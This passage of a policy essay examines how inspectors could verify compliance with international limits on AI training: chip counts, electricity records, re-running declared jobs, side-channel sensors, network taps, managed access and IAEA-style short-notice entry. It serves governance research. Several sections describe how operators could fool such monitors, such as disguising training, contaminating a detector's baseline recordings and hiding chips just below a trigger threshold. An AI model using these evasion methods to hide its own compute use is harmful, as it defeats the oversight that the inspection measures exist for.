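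The electricity supply is much harder to fake. A building with a 10-megawatt supply can run about 7,100 H100-type chips at 1.4 kilowatts each. If inspectors find only 2,000, the owner has to explain the spare capacity. The owner may be planning to expand, or may have removed about 5,000 chips the night before the inspection.

The power company also keeps its own record of past electricity use. Running 1,600 chips continuously for 90 days uses about 4,800 megawatt-hours, which an owner who claimed the chips had been sitting in boxes would struggle to explain. But electricity use would be much the same whether the chips had trained a forbidden model or answered customers' questions.

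Staff might fill in some gaps. Baker and colleagues count interviews among the methods that need the least preparation, but their value depends on how well accomplices can lie. Inspectors should talk to electricians, cleaners and security guards as well as engineers. A manager can coach a few senior people in a day, but at least ten crews would know if 200 servers left overnight.

Inspectors may not have to prove what the chips computed. If an agreement required owners to register every large group of chips, 1,600 unregistered chips would be a violation even if they had never run a program. Proof of what the chips computed matters most at a declared data centre, where the owner is allowed to have them. It also matters at a site the owner has already emptied, but inspectors will usually be unable to get it there.

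### Checking the operator's account

The simplest check on what a declared data centre has computed is the chip-hour bookkeeping described earlier. A site with 10,000 H100-type chips has 21.6 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If the logged jobs account for 20 million, 1.6 million are unaccounted for. That is enough for a run of 10²⁴ operations, which takes about 0.7 million chip-hours, but not for a run of 10²⁵, which takes about 6.9 million.

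This works only if the log is true. An operator could record a forbidden training run as ordinary customer service, or say that a job used 1,000 chips when it used 500. Scher and Thiergart suggest re-running part of the declared work to catch such lies. For a training job, this could work as follows:

1. The operator keeps the code, the data and copies of the model saved at regular intervals.
2. Inspectors pick a stretch between two saved copies at random, after the operator has committed to the records.
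3. A separate computer starts from the earlier copy and repeats the work.
4. Inspectors compare the result with the later copy, and the time taken with the time in the log.

If the results match, the operator probably did the work it declared. If the repeat takes half the time recorded in the log, the operator may have used the other half for something else. Small differences in the results are harder to judge, because AI chips do not always give exactly the same answer when they repeat a calculation.

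Repeating the work on the operator's own computers would be unreliable, since the operator could rig them. The operator would object to using the inspectors' computers, because it would have to hand over its code and model. Scher and Thiergart therefore want a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which they admit is "a tall order". *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only three include re-running declared work.

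Re-running also works only if the operator kept the records. An agreement could require declared data centres to keep them and treat missing ones as a violation, but the operator of a secret site would have no reason to comply.

### Sensors outside the chip

Inspectors could also install equipment that records what chips are doing, so they rely less on the operator's files. Researchers have recently tested several versions. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a current probe to record one Nvidia H200 chip as it ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. From five-second recordings, their software told training apart from inference (using a finished model) and from other computing with 97% accuracy. Training was easiest to recognise when the chip was updating the model.

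Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings from the chip's own sensors instead. They disguised 59 of their 93 training jobs as something else. This approach needs no extra hardware, but inspectors have to trust readings that the operator might be able to fake.

Operators can make both methods less reliable by disguising training. Kimpson (2026) reports in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* that detection fell to 43% in Rahman and Tajdari's tests when the operator trained only a small add-on to the model and mixed that training with other work. A similar disguise cut Gargiulo and Kulp's detection rate to between 48% and 88%, although a second test that looked for each update to the model raised it to at least 98%.

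Kimpson recorded the current an H200 drew during permitted work and used software to flag anything that looked different, rather than teaching the software to recognise training. The software caught at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained hidden training. In a continuous test it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

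The weak point is the recording of permitted work. Kimpson set the alarm threshold from about 28 minutes of these recordings. Adding 90 seconds of training to them made the monitor miss one type of hidden training, with no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would have to watch the operator closely during the recording, and later test the monitor with disguised training of their own. Kimpson used one chip and a model of 168 million parameters, so a real data centre running many models could be much harder to monitor.

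An ordinary electricity meter reveals much less. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, used measurements from Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much hidden work a meter could miss. The energy needed for one operation varied about 25-fold, mainly with the number format, so an operator could save energy on declared work and use it for hidden work. In the worst case, hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity could not be ruled out from the meter readings. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a number format that runs twice as fast. If declared work fills 42% of the time, the remaining 58% at double speed gives 1.16.

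With the strictest additional checks, including re-running the declared work, the figure fell to 0.059. That is a large improvement, but at a data centre with 100,000 H100-type chips, 5.9% of capacity would be 5,900 chips, more than the 3,200 needed for a 90-day run of 10²⁵ operations.

### Watching the network

Chips in an ordinary training run must exchange data, whereas separate copies of a finished model can work without communicating. An agreement could therefore restrict training by limiting how much data moves between groups of chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI's researchers, allows for such limits alongside cameras and re-running computations.

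Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, built a small working version with two linked computers and four chips. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the computers, while text, image and video generation stayed below 1 megabyte a second. A limit of 1 megabyte a second would therefore slow training drastically without affecting customers much. Loading a model onto the chips briefly exceeded the limit, so operators would need an exception for that.

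Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried DiLoCo, a method for training across distant sites. It cut the traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but they concluded that the limit still held. Better methods may weaken it. The limit also doesn't stop a developer from training a small model within a single group of chips.

A network tap would collect more evidence by copying the traffic itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a gateway on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway turns each piece of traffic into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors receive only the hashes. Later they choose some at random, and the operator must produce the matching data for a secure facility to check. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random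 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

Cankaya and colleagues have not built the gateway, though they think a small team could make a demonstration device in a few months. The gateway is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving over the network. It does not directly prevent the work, and guards would still have to stop people from carrying results out on a drive.

### What still has to be built

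Inspectors can already count chips, install cameras, read electricity meters and interview staff. A cooperative operator can give them logs and rerun a job while they watch. If doubts remain, Koopmanschap and Barten propose a shutdown. If chips rent for $2 an hour, shutting down 1,600 of them for a week would cost an innocent owner about $540,000.

Inspectors will have to wait longer for reliable evidence of what a hostile state's chips have computed. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. In the first main part of their plan, operators would install verification devices that do one narrow job. In the second, states would set up a data centre, checked by both sides, where inspectors could analyse secret code and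 data without taking copies home.

Scher and Thiergart describe one such device, a small secure processor that sits beside an AI chip inside a tamper-proof case. It could save samples of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared job. Because the processor can be much slower than the AI chip, it can be simpler and easier to secure. They estimated in late 2024 that engineers would need one to two years to develop a basic version that reports a chip's location, and another year to make enough of them and fit them to existing chips.

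A meter inside the AI chip would take longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop one, then four more years before enough chips had it. Ansari suggests aiming for equipment that reveals tampering, since no device can resist every attack.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Ulyssean built a prototype network tap in 2025 and the hardware firm Amodo Design built another in 2026. But only four of the 17 engineering tasks for this approach were under way, according to an Amodo progress report described in the documentation for *Fides*, an open-source software model of such a tap.

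### Managed access for AI

At a nuclear site, the host can often cover a secret machine and still let inspectors see what they need to check. This is harder at a data centre because the same chips can do both permitted and forbidden work. The code and data that would show which kind of work they are doing may be what the owner needs to protect.

A sensible access plan would start with the least revealing evidence. Inspectors would count chips, read meters and add up chip-hours before asking what any job contained. They could often stop there, because they only need to account for enough chip-hours to leave too few for a forbidden run. The owner could keep private what the remaining chip-hours were used for.

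To protect **model weights**, the numbers that make up a trained model, inspectors should not connect anything to the operator's network or carry storage devices. They could bring two identical meters and let the host choose one to take apart while they use the other. If they have to check a model, both sides could agree on a program that examines it and reports only whether it matches the log. Lawfare describes methods of this kind, in which one party proves the result of a calculation without revealing the data. The two sides would still need a computer that both trust to run the program.

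**Customers' data** should rarely be a problem. Inspectors can work from a list of chips, hours and dates, with codes in place of customers' names. The operator would reveal a name only if inspectors had questions about that customer's usage.

A company testing an unreleased chip design could let inspectors count sealed modules and measure their electricity use without opening or photographing them. Inspectors would also need to know how fast the chip is. The company could run an agreed test, but it would have an incentive to run the chip slowly, so inspectors should compare the result with the chip's power use and the factory's records.

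**Military work** is the hardest case. Scher and Thiergart advise building AI data centres away from sensitive military installations, so that inspectors can visit one without seeing the other. If a site does both civilian and military work, the host could cover the military racks, provided they held too few chips for a forbidden training run. Under a limit of 10²⁵ operations, covering 500 H100-type chips would be a modest risk, because they would take about 19 months to reach the limit. But 30,000 chips could reach it in about ten days, so covering that many would make the visit almost pointless. A government could also put 500 covered chips at each of ten sites, so the agreement would have to limit the total number of covered chips in the country.

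### A cloud company, a university and a start-up

A cloud company rents computing to thousands of customers and usually has good records. Ansari rates cloud billing data, which include chip types and chip-hours, as usable for monitoring now. Inspectors might, for example, suspect a customer of training a forbidden model at one of the company's data centres. The coded list might show five accounts that each used 700 H100-type chips for the same 90 days, a total of 7.6 million chip-hours and enough for a run of 10²⁵ operations. The inspectors would then ask who paid for those five accounts only.

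If one firm paid for all five, the inspectors can ask it to explain the work and re-run a sample. A careful cheater would have spread the accounts across several cloud companies, so that none of them would see the total. Billing records may also be of little use if the cloud company did the training itself, because it might not bill itself. The inspectors would then have to compare the bills with the site's chip count and electricity use.

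A university that owns its chips may have no bills, but a shared cluster normally keeps a log of who used which machines. Suppose a university has 400 H100-type chips, and inspectors want to know whether anyone used them for a run of 10²⁴ operations during a 90-day term. The cluster had 864,000 chip-hours available in that time, and the run would have taken about 690,000. If inspectors can confirm that more than 174,000 chip-hours, about a fifth of the total, were used for other work or left idle, too few would have been left for the run.

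The university could therefore open its climate and astronomy jobs to inspectors and keep its medical research closed, since patient records are much more sensitive. The inspectors should ask for more than the minimum, because a skilled team might use the chips more efficiently than the calculation assumes. They would also have to consider whether the cluster had done only part of a larger run. Students and technicians would be useful witnesses, since a project that took over most of a shared cluster for three months would have frustrated other users waiting for access.

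The start-up has ten employees, a few laptops and an account with a cloud company. Inspectors who visited its office would find no AI chips to count, and its engineers could delete their files before anyone arrived. The best evidence is at the cloud company, whose records show how many chips the start-up rented and when. Inspectors should go there first, or at least ask the cloud company to preserve its records before the start-up learns of the visit.

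If the start-up rented 3,500 chips for three months, its founders would have to show what they did with them. The company's whole value may lie in its model, so they would have good reason to refuse to hand over a copy. Until a trusted data centre exists, an engineer could repeat a short part of the training on rented chips while inspectors watched. This would be weaker evidence than an independent repeat, because the engineer would control the software. The rented chips may also be in another country, in which case inspectors would need both governments to cooperate.

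## Does an AI agreement need a similar power?

An agreement to cap training runs would probably need a right to enter sites at short notice if the parties were rivals and a few thousand chips were enough to break the cap. The parties could do without one if they only wanted the largest AI companies to test their models and report accidents. None of the AI agreements that governments were discussing in December 2026 appears to include such a right, though most of the detailed proposals from researchers include on-site inspectors.

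### The case for a right of entry

The case for a similar power starts from the completeness problem. A cap on training depends on complete declarations, because a party can break it at a data centre it hasn't declared. Private firms, cloud providers and universities hold most of the chips, so access to government buildings alone would not be enough. Inspectors also need to reach a suspected site before its owner can empty it.

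How important it is to find every hidden training run depends on the agreement's purpose. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a bargain in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and accept monitoring of them, but otherwise keep developing AI. Each side mainly wants warning of what the other is doing, so one hidden run would be a setback but might not ruin the bargain. The MIRI draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) aims to halt dangerous advances, and a single hidden run could defeat that purpose.

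The size of the hidden training run matters too. At the recent pace of improvement in training methods, a cheater with a tenth of the leaders' compute could match their present models in about two years. Rivals who mainly fear falling behind might accept that risk, but governments worried about what such a model could do would gain only about two years.

Private owners hold most of the chips, but some owners matter much more than others. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage thinks it may be quite feasible to track the ten largest data centres, because each costs billions of dollars, but much harder to track the top 100 or 1,000. Under a cap of 10²⁶ operations, inspectors would deal mostly with large companies that have lawyers and security staff. A university with 400 chips becomes relevant only if the cap is near 10²⁴. Cloud companies matter at every level,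 because their customers can rent chips they could not afford to buy.

Inspectors can count chips today, and Ansari rates physical inspection as usable now, though it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Ansari also describes a four-level scheme for auditing AI developers. Its top level combines short-notice inspections with destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception, but the scheme's designers considered the highest levels not yet feasible. An agreement could therefore use short-notice visits to find unregistered chips sooner than it could use them to show what registered chips had computed.

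### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, none of them called on-site inspection. The last column of the table is an inference from how each layer works.

| Layer | How it works | Would outsiders need access? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Chips record traces of their work for confidential analysis | Possibly, to replace insecure chips |
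| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Yes, to install and protect the devices |
| Sensors outside the chip | Meters and repeated calculations show whether declared jobs add up | Yes, to install and protect the sensors |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | No |
| Interviews | Verifiers question staff and look for inconsistencies | Yes, to the people |
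| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted signals and hacking | No |

Baker and colleagues expect that each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. The first three would then have to cover every chip that mattered, including those sold before the agreement. A network tap, for example, can't record a chip that nobody has connected to it. Until the hardware has that coverage, finding a hidden data centre would depend mainly on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence.

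Suppose each of those three had an even chance of exposing a secret project. If their failures were unrelated, the project would escape all three only one time in eight. But a government that kept tight control of its staff would weaken all three at once, so the odds of escape could be much higher. The proposal is also meant to detect work that uses thousands of chips for several months, so there is little reason to expect it to catch a run on 300 chips.

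The layers also don't remove the need to follow up a lead. If a technician gives verifiers the address of a secret data centre, they can ask the government about it, study satellite images and wait for a second source, but at some point somebody has to inspect the site. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers could presume a violation if a party refused to cooperate, and that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation. The second rule would have been useful in 2020, when Iran disputed whether it had denied access.

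### What earlier treaties suggest

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari looked for a suitable inspection system in a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, which covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Under two-party treaties, states inspected each other directly in 95% of cases. Under treaties with many parties, an international institution supplied the inspectors in 47.4% of cases. The researchers conclude that an AI treaty with many parties would need its own inspectorate, since hundreds of states can't easily organise visits to one another. They don't want to give the job to the IAEA.

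Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other did. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore recommend relying mainly on continuous monitoring for AI. It would draw on electricity-grid data, chip exports, patterns of cloud use and readings that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit when something looked wrong or a party asked, and would make routine visits to the largest sites.

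This order makes sense for declared data centres but is less convincing for hidden ones. The IAEA's cameras cover places that states have declared, so they would not have led inspectors to the warehouse at Turquzabad. The organisation preparing to enforce the nuclear test ban has a worldwide monitoring network of 337 facilities, which can detect a distant nuclear explosion because it shakes the ground, but a data centre sends out no comparable signal. The database also records what treaties contain, which is weak evidence of what worked.

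The most useful part of the proposal is its automatic trigger. Some treaties let one state demand a "challenge" inspection of another, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states tend not to use this right when the suspected violator has a powerful protector. Under their plan, an unusual compute reading would start an inspection without any government having to accuse another.

Complementary access already solves part of this problem, because IAEA staff can raise a question themselves. An automatic trigger would take the decision away from the staff too, protecting them from political pressure. But cheaters would then know the threshold. If inspectors had to act when 1,000 chips went missing, a government could hide 900, and 900 H100-type chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in about ten and a half months. The inspectorate should therefore be able to request visits below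 the threshold too.

Two-party treaties also contain bans on concealment that are worth borrowing. All seven such bans in the database are in two-party treaties, as are all ten clauses that forbid interference with satellites and other national monitoring. In an AI treaty, a ban on concealment could make it a violation to disguise a data centre's cooling equipment, regardless of what the chips inside were used for.

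Andersson Sundén and colleagues also warn that recruiting inspectors could be difficult. International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI developer may earn $500,000 to $3 million. This pay gap is a serious problem for checking training logs, but less so for counting chips and reading meters, which an electrician could learn to do. Inspection rules would also need frequent revision because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical weapons inspectors' rules from 1997 still largely hold.

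Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, comes closest to a direct test of whether the IAEA's methods would transfer. The paper compares 24 of the Agency's tools with possible AI versions and asks how hard each would be technically, institutionally and politically, and how soon it could start. It discusses three in detail:

- **Open-source monitoring** gets a high rating. The IAEA's system collects news, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day, and analysts check the results. Independent researchers could build an AI version without anyone's permission.
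- **Voluntary reporting** gets a medium rating. AI developers already publish some information about their models, and could add summaries of their compute use.
- **Itemised hardware lists** for data centres get a low rating for now, because they would need a central body with the power to demand them.

None of the three is a visit, and Krawec leaves the workings of the Additional Protocol outside the paper's scope. By the paper's reasoning, though, complementary access would probably get a low rating today because, while the technical part is easy, a right of entry needs a central body even more than a hardware list does. The ratings measure what is achievable soon, not what an agreement would eventually need. Open-source monitoring would still be a good first step, because inspectors need leads to follow.

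### Objections to the nuclear model

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn think the whole approach is mistaken. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), they describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works because its members control materials that others can't get elsewhere. AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers already move them, Chinese manufacturers may catch up, and better methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Once someone has trained a model, others can copy it indefinitely.

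Much of this argument has held up well, but it counts more against relying on export controls than against a right of entry. If chips are diverted from the official supply chain, a registry will have gaps, and inspectors will have more reason to visit suspicious buildings. But if dangerous models eventually need only a few hundred chips, a right of entry won't save the agreement, because there will be too many possible buildings and too few signs visible from outside.

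Horowitz and Kahn also point out that the first nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. This makes it hard to choose a threshold for inspectors to enforce. The IAEA can explain why 25 kilograms of uranium-235 matters, but a run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations is hardly more dangerous than one of 0.9 × 10²⁵. Baker and colleagues partly agree, saying that even perfect verification of a technical rule wouldn't show that the rule addressed the real danger. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence could give its first owner a lasting advantage, but consider this unproven. MIRI's draft is meant to prevent that outcome, so Horowitz and Kahn disagree with MIRI more about AI itself than about inspection.

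Klyman and Piliero make a related objection in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). They argue that nuclear inspectors have a fairly clear line to watch, because a country can run power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, and that AI has no such line between civil and military work. The line is clear for reactors but much less so in the laboratories that the Protocol covers, where a laser that separates medical isotopes may also be a step towards enrichment. An AI agreement could avoid disputes about purpose by requiring owners to register every large group of chips, whatever they used them for.

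Stewart (2023) argues in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* that states built up nuclear safeguards because they agreed on the threat, whereas nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world. According to Digital Watch's summary of the argument, *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, Stewart also stressed that private companies dominate AI and that AI is intangible. The Protocol already reaches private companies through national law, and chips are tangible even though models aren't. But Stewart is probably right about consensus, because a government that doesn't believe in the danger has little reason to let foreigners into its companies' data centres.

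Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on standard-setting bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration. That approach would suit an agreement about testing models or reporting accidents, since most large companies have reasons to cooperate, but it would do little about a party that signed an agreement and then hid a data centre.

### What Iran teaches Brundage

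Brundage defends an "IAEA for AI" and thinks critics underrate the comparison. Such a body would need access to the largest data centres and to information about the chip supply, and all sides would have to trust the facts it reports. Brundage considers compute easier to monitor than nuclear technology. TSMC in Taiwan makes most cutting-edge chips, using machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML, whereas nine countries have nuclear weapons.

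But Brundage also draws a warning from the bombing of Iran in June 2025, which happened even though most governments accepted the IAEA's main findings about Iran. Inspectors could measure enrichment fairly well, but they couldn't determine whether Iran's leaders had decided to build a weapon, and the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about that. Similarly, inspectors might count every chip in an AI laboratory and still not know whether its engineers had turned off an important safety feature.

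The other problem is that there may be much less time to respond to a violation. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, which left time to respond if Iran broke the deal. Brundage thinks the equivalent time for some dangerous step in AI could be months, or conceivably minutes. Iran kept inspectors out of Varamin for about seven months in 2020. In that time, an AI developer could complete two 90-day training runs and copy the finished models abroad.

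A right of entry for AI would have to come with faster consequences than the IAEA's Board can arrange. Daley says that a system that detects a forbidden run after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Daley wants the parties to agree beforehand on a rapid challenge process and a series of responses, such as extra inspections or loss of market access.

Daley also gives the best reason to keep the right narrow. Inspectors who check a data centre can learn how quickly a country could mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which buildings are used for military work. A government that fears this will restrict access, which leaves its rival more uncertain. The rival's domestic critics then call the agreement unverifiable and demand more access, which makes the first government more afraid. Better AI tools could worsen this cycle, because analysts could infer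 more from the same data. Daley's partial remedy is to let the inspected side check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on.

### Substitutes for short-notice entry

Governments might avoid some of this trouble by using other methods. The candidates are a chip registry, national intelligence, whistleblowers and access by invitation.

Inspectors can use a **chip registry** to find out how many chips are missing, but usually not where they are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. Some would confirm that chips are still in an authorised place, others that the buyer is legitimate or that nobody is using the chips for a banned purpose. The Commerce Department, exporters or accredited auditors could carry out these checks, and Avellar and Grunewald think the same checks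 could support a future international agreement. Under such an agreement, a rival country would want its own people or neutral inspectors to take part. If the chips themselves could provide reliable proof of their location, inspectors would need to make far fewer visits.

**National intelligence** is the most common answer in the literature for finding hidden data centres. Of the eight proposals compared by Koopmanschap and Barten, six include satellite surveillance, five whistleblower protection, and four human intelligence and interviews. Intelligence agencies don't need the accused state's consent, and they found Iran's plant at Fordow. But they don't like to reveal their sources, and the accused state can call the evidence a forgery, as Iran did. When one government privately suspects a site, a visit produces evidence that others can judge. Smaller parties have the most to gain from visits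 because they have few satellites or spies.

Some possible hiding places also need more study. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) begins by observing that nobody had seriously investigated how easy such data centres would be to detect. An agreement might need to specify whether inspectors could access the seabed.

Whistleblowers can supply details that satellites can't, such as a room number or the name of a project. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the paper by Scher and Thiergart, whistleblowers would supplement other methods, and visits could start almost immediately with current technology but would require a closer agreement between the parties. A single whistleblower's report is easy to deny. If the address can't be checked quickly, the government may identify the whistleblower before inspectors can locate the chips.

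**Access by invitation** would work best if both parties wanted to show that they were complying. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes "whole-lab inspections", in which the United States and China would send human auditors to monitor each other's leading AI laboratories comprehensively. The auditors might notice if hundreds of chips or a team of senior researchers disappeared, but the host would not invite them to a laboratory whose existence it denied.

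A legal right of access doesn't guarantee entry either, as Iran showed. But unlike an invitation, it sets a deadline, and a host that misses it is clearly in breach. This matters little between allies, who would normally grant access anyway, but a good deal between rivals, because a host with no duty to admit inspectors can always postpone the visit.

The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared don't cover whether their measures would still work as the compute threshold falls. The table below is a judgement based on the chip numbers and detection problems described earlier.

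| Limit on a training run | If the parties largely trust each other | If each expects the other to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations at one site (about 32,000 H100-type chips) | A registry and satellite images could replace entry | Intelligence could probably find the building, and permanent monitors could watch known sites. Entry would help to settle disputes |
| 10²⁶ operations over many sites, or 10²⁵ (about 3,200 chips) | A registry could replace entry if hosts normally agreed to visits | Nothing listed here fully replaces entry, because the other methods would produce suspicions that someone had to check |
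| 10²⁴ operations (about 320 chips) | A registry and whistleblowers might do, if the parties tolerated some cheating | Nothing replaces entry, but inspectors would rarely know where to go |

A right of entry is most useful in the middle row of the table. Buildings in the top row are hard to hide anyway, and in the bottom row inspectors would have so few good leads that the right might mainly deter nervous owners. If better methods keep reducing the compute that dangerous models need, an agreement that starts with the top row will have to cover the lower rows too. It would be easier to negotiate a right of entry at the start than after the first accusation.

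Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) draws a similar lesson for AI. It recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with powers and precedents that would let governments close the gaps quickly once they had the political will. The history of safeguards supports this advice, since the IAEA got much of the access it needed only after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program.

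Agreements that restrict AI research as well as large training runs would need even wider powers. Researchers can test ideas on relatively few chips, so there may be no large building to find. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests international search warrants for properties, files and computers, possibly with approval from an international judge whom the host country had accepted. This is probably the closest AI proposal to complementary access. It goes further in some ways, since IAEA inspectors at an undeclared location can't demand to see files. The judge would give private owners some protection, but a host that disliked a request could delay the judge's appointment or ignore the warrant.

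### Would a single national project remove the need?

If each government merged its country's leading AI developers into one national project and banned everyone else from large training runs, a treaty partner would have one declared counterpart instead of a changing group of companies. The partner could send inspectors to live beside the project's data centres, as thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. The government would own or control the sites, so it wouldn't need a warrant to let inspectors in. It would also find it harder to blame a private company for a violation.

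Even after a merger, the partner would still have to check that no other project existed, which Baker and colleagues treat as a separate task from accounting for known data centres. Most countries already run their nuclear work through a few state bodies, but that didn't prevent secret work in Iran or South Korea.

A national project would also leave many chips outside it, because companies would still need them to run finished models for customers. If a country had 5 million H100-type chips and the project took 80% of them, the remaining million could carry out about 31 90-day training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once. The ban would make any such run illegal, but inspectors would still need a way to detect it.

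Hidden work would in some respects be harder to find under a national project than among competing companies. Companies watch one another, publish results and hire each other's staff, and their suppliers keep records. A national project could replace much of this with a secret budget and security clearances. It might also include military work, which would make its host more reluctant to grant access. A partner with permanent monitors inside the declared project could reasonably accept fewer short-notice visits there, but it would need at least as strong a right to visit places outside it.

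### Where governments stood in December 2026

| Text | Status | What it would do | International inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary, signed on 29 September 2026 | Six companies adopt internal controls, audits and board oversight | No |
| Manchester Compact | British proposal for its 2027 presidency of the G20 | Human control of AI, disclosure of risks, checks by independent experts and beneficial use | None mentioned |
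| MIRI's draft treaty | Researchers' proposal | A coalition led by the United States and China restricts AI training and research | Yes, with outside monitoring of data centres |

The White House Accord relies on companies to check themselves with help from independent auditors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that it leaves room for later federal legislation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The auditors could gain useful experience of what outsiders can check, but they would have no mandate to look for anyone's undeclared chips.

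Britain's plan goes a little further. One of the Compact's four guardrails is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The announcement doesn't say who would appoint the experts or whether a developer could refuse them. Britain's AI Security Institute was due to publish more detailed standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

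The British government also wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order can work for a statement of principles, but it would cause trouble for a right of entry. Britain would need a law with reporting duties, warrants and penalties before it could honour a promise of access at a day's notice.

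Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of the United States and China. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) says the American delegation to the February 2026 summit set out "the rejection of global governance" of AI. The summit's declaration stressed industry-led voluntary measures, according to MeriTalk. The G20 already has one AI text from 2026, the G20 Research Group's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), but it opens with productivity, industry and jobs.

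The United States and China, the two largest holders of AI chips, are also building rival groups. Xi Jinping launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026. The following month, the United States was preparing to tell dozens of countries that they couldn't belong to both China's group and its own, according to *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026). Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both. If each group set up its own inspectors, they would mostly visit the group's own members, and the building that worried a government most would probably be in a country that belonged to the other group.

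There are some signs of interest in verification. Beijing announced new government talks on AI as a result of the May 2026 summit between Xi and President Trump, although Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Washington had issued no matching statement. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that on 28 July, leading figures at all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodo makes verification hardware, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

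In November, Shih, Song and colleagues explored three kinds of verification, based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure (*US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, 2026). They consider some of these methods more mature than others and call for more testing with public authorities and companies. Joint tests would let engineers from both countries find out what a visit or a sensor reveals before either government had to accept one at a real data centre.
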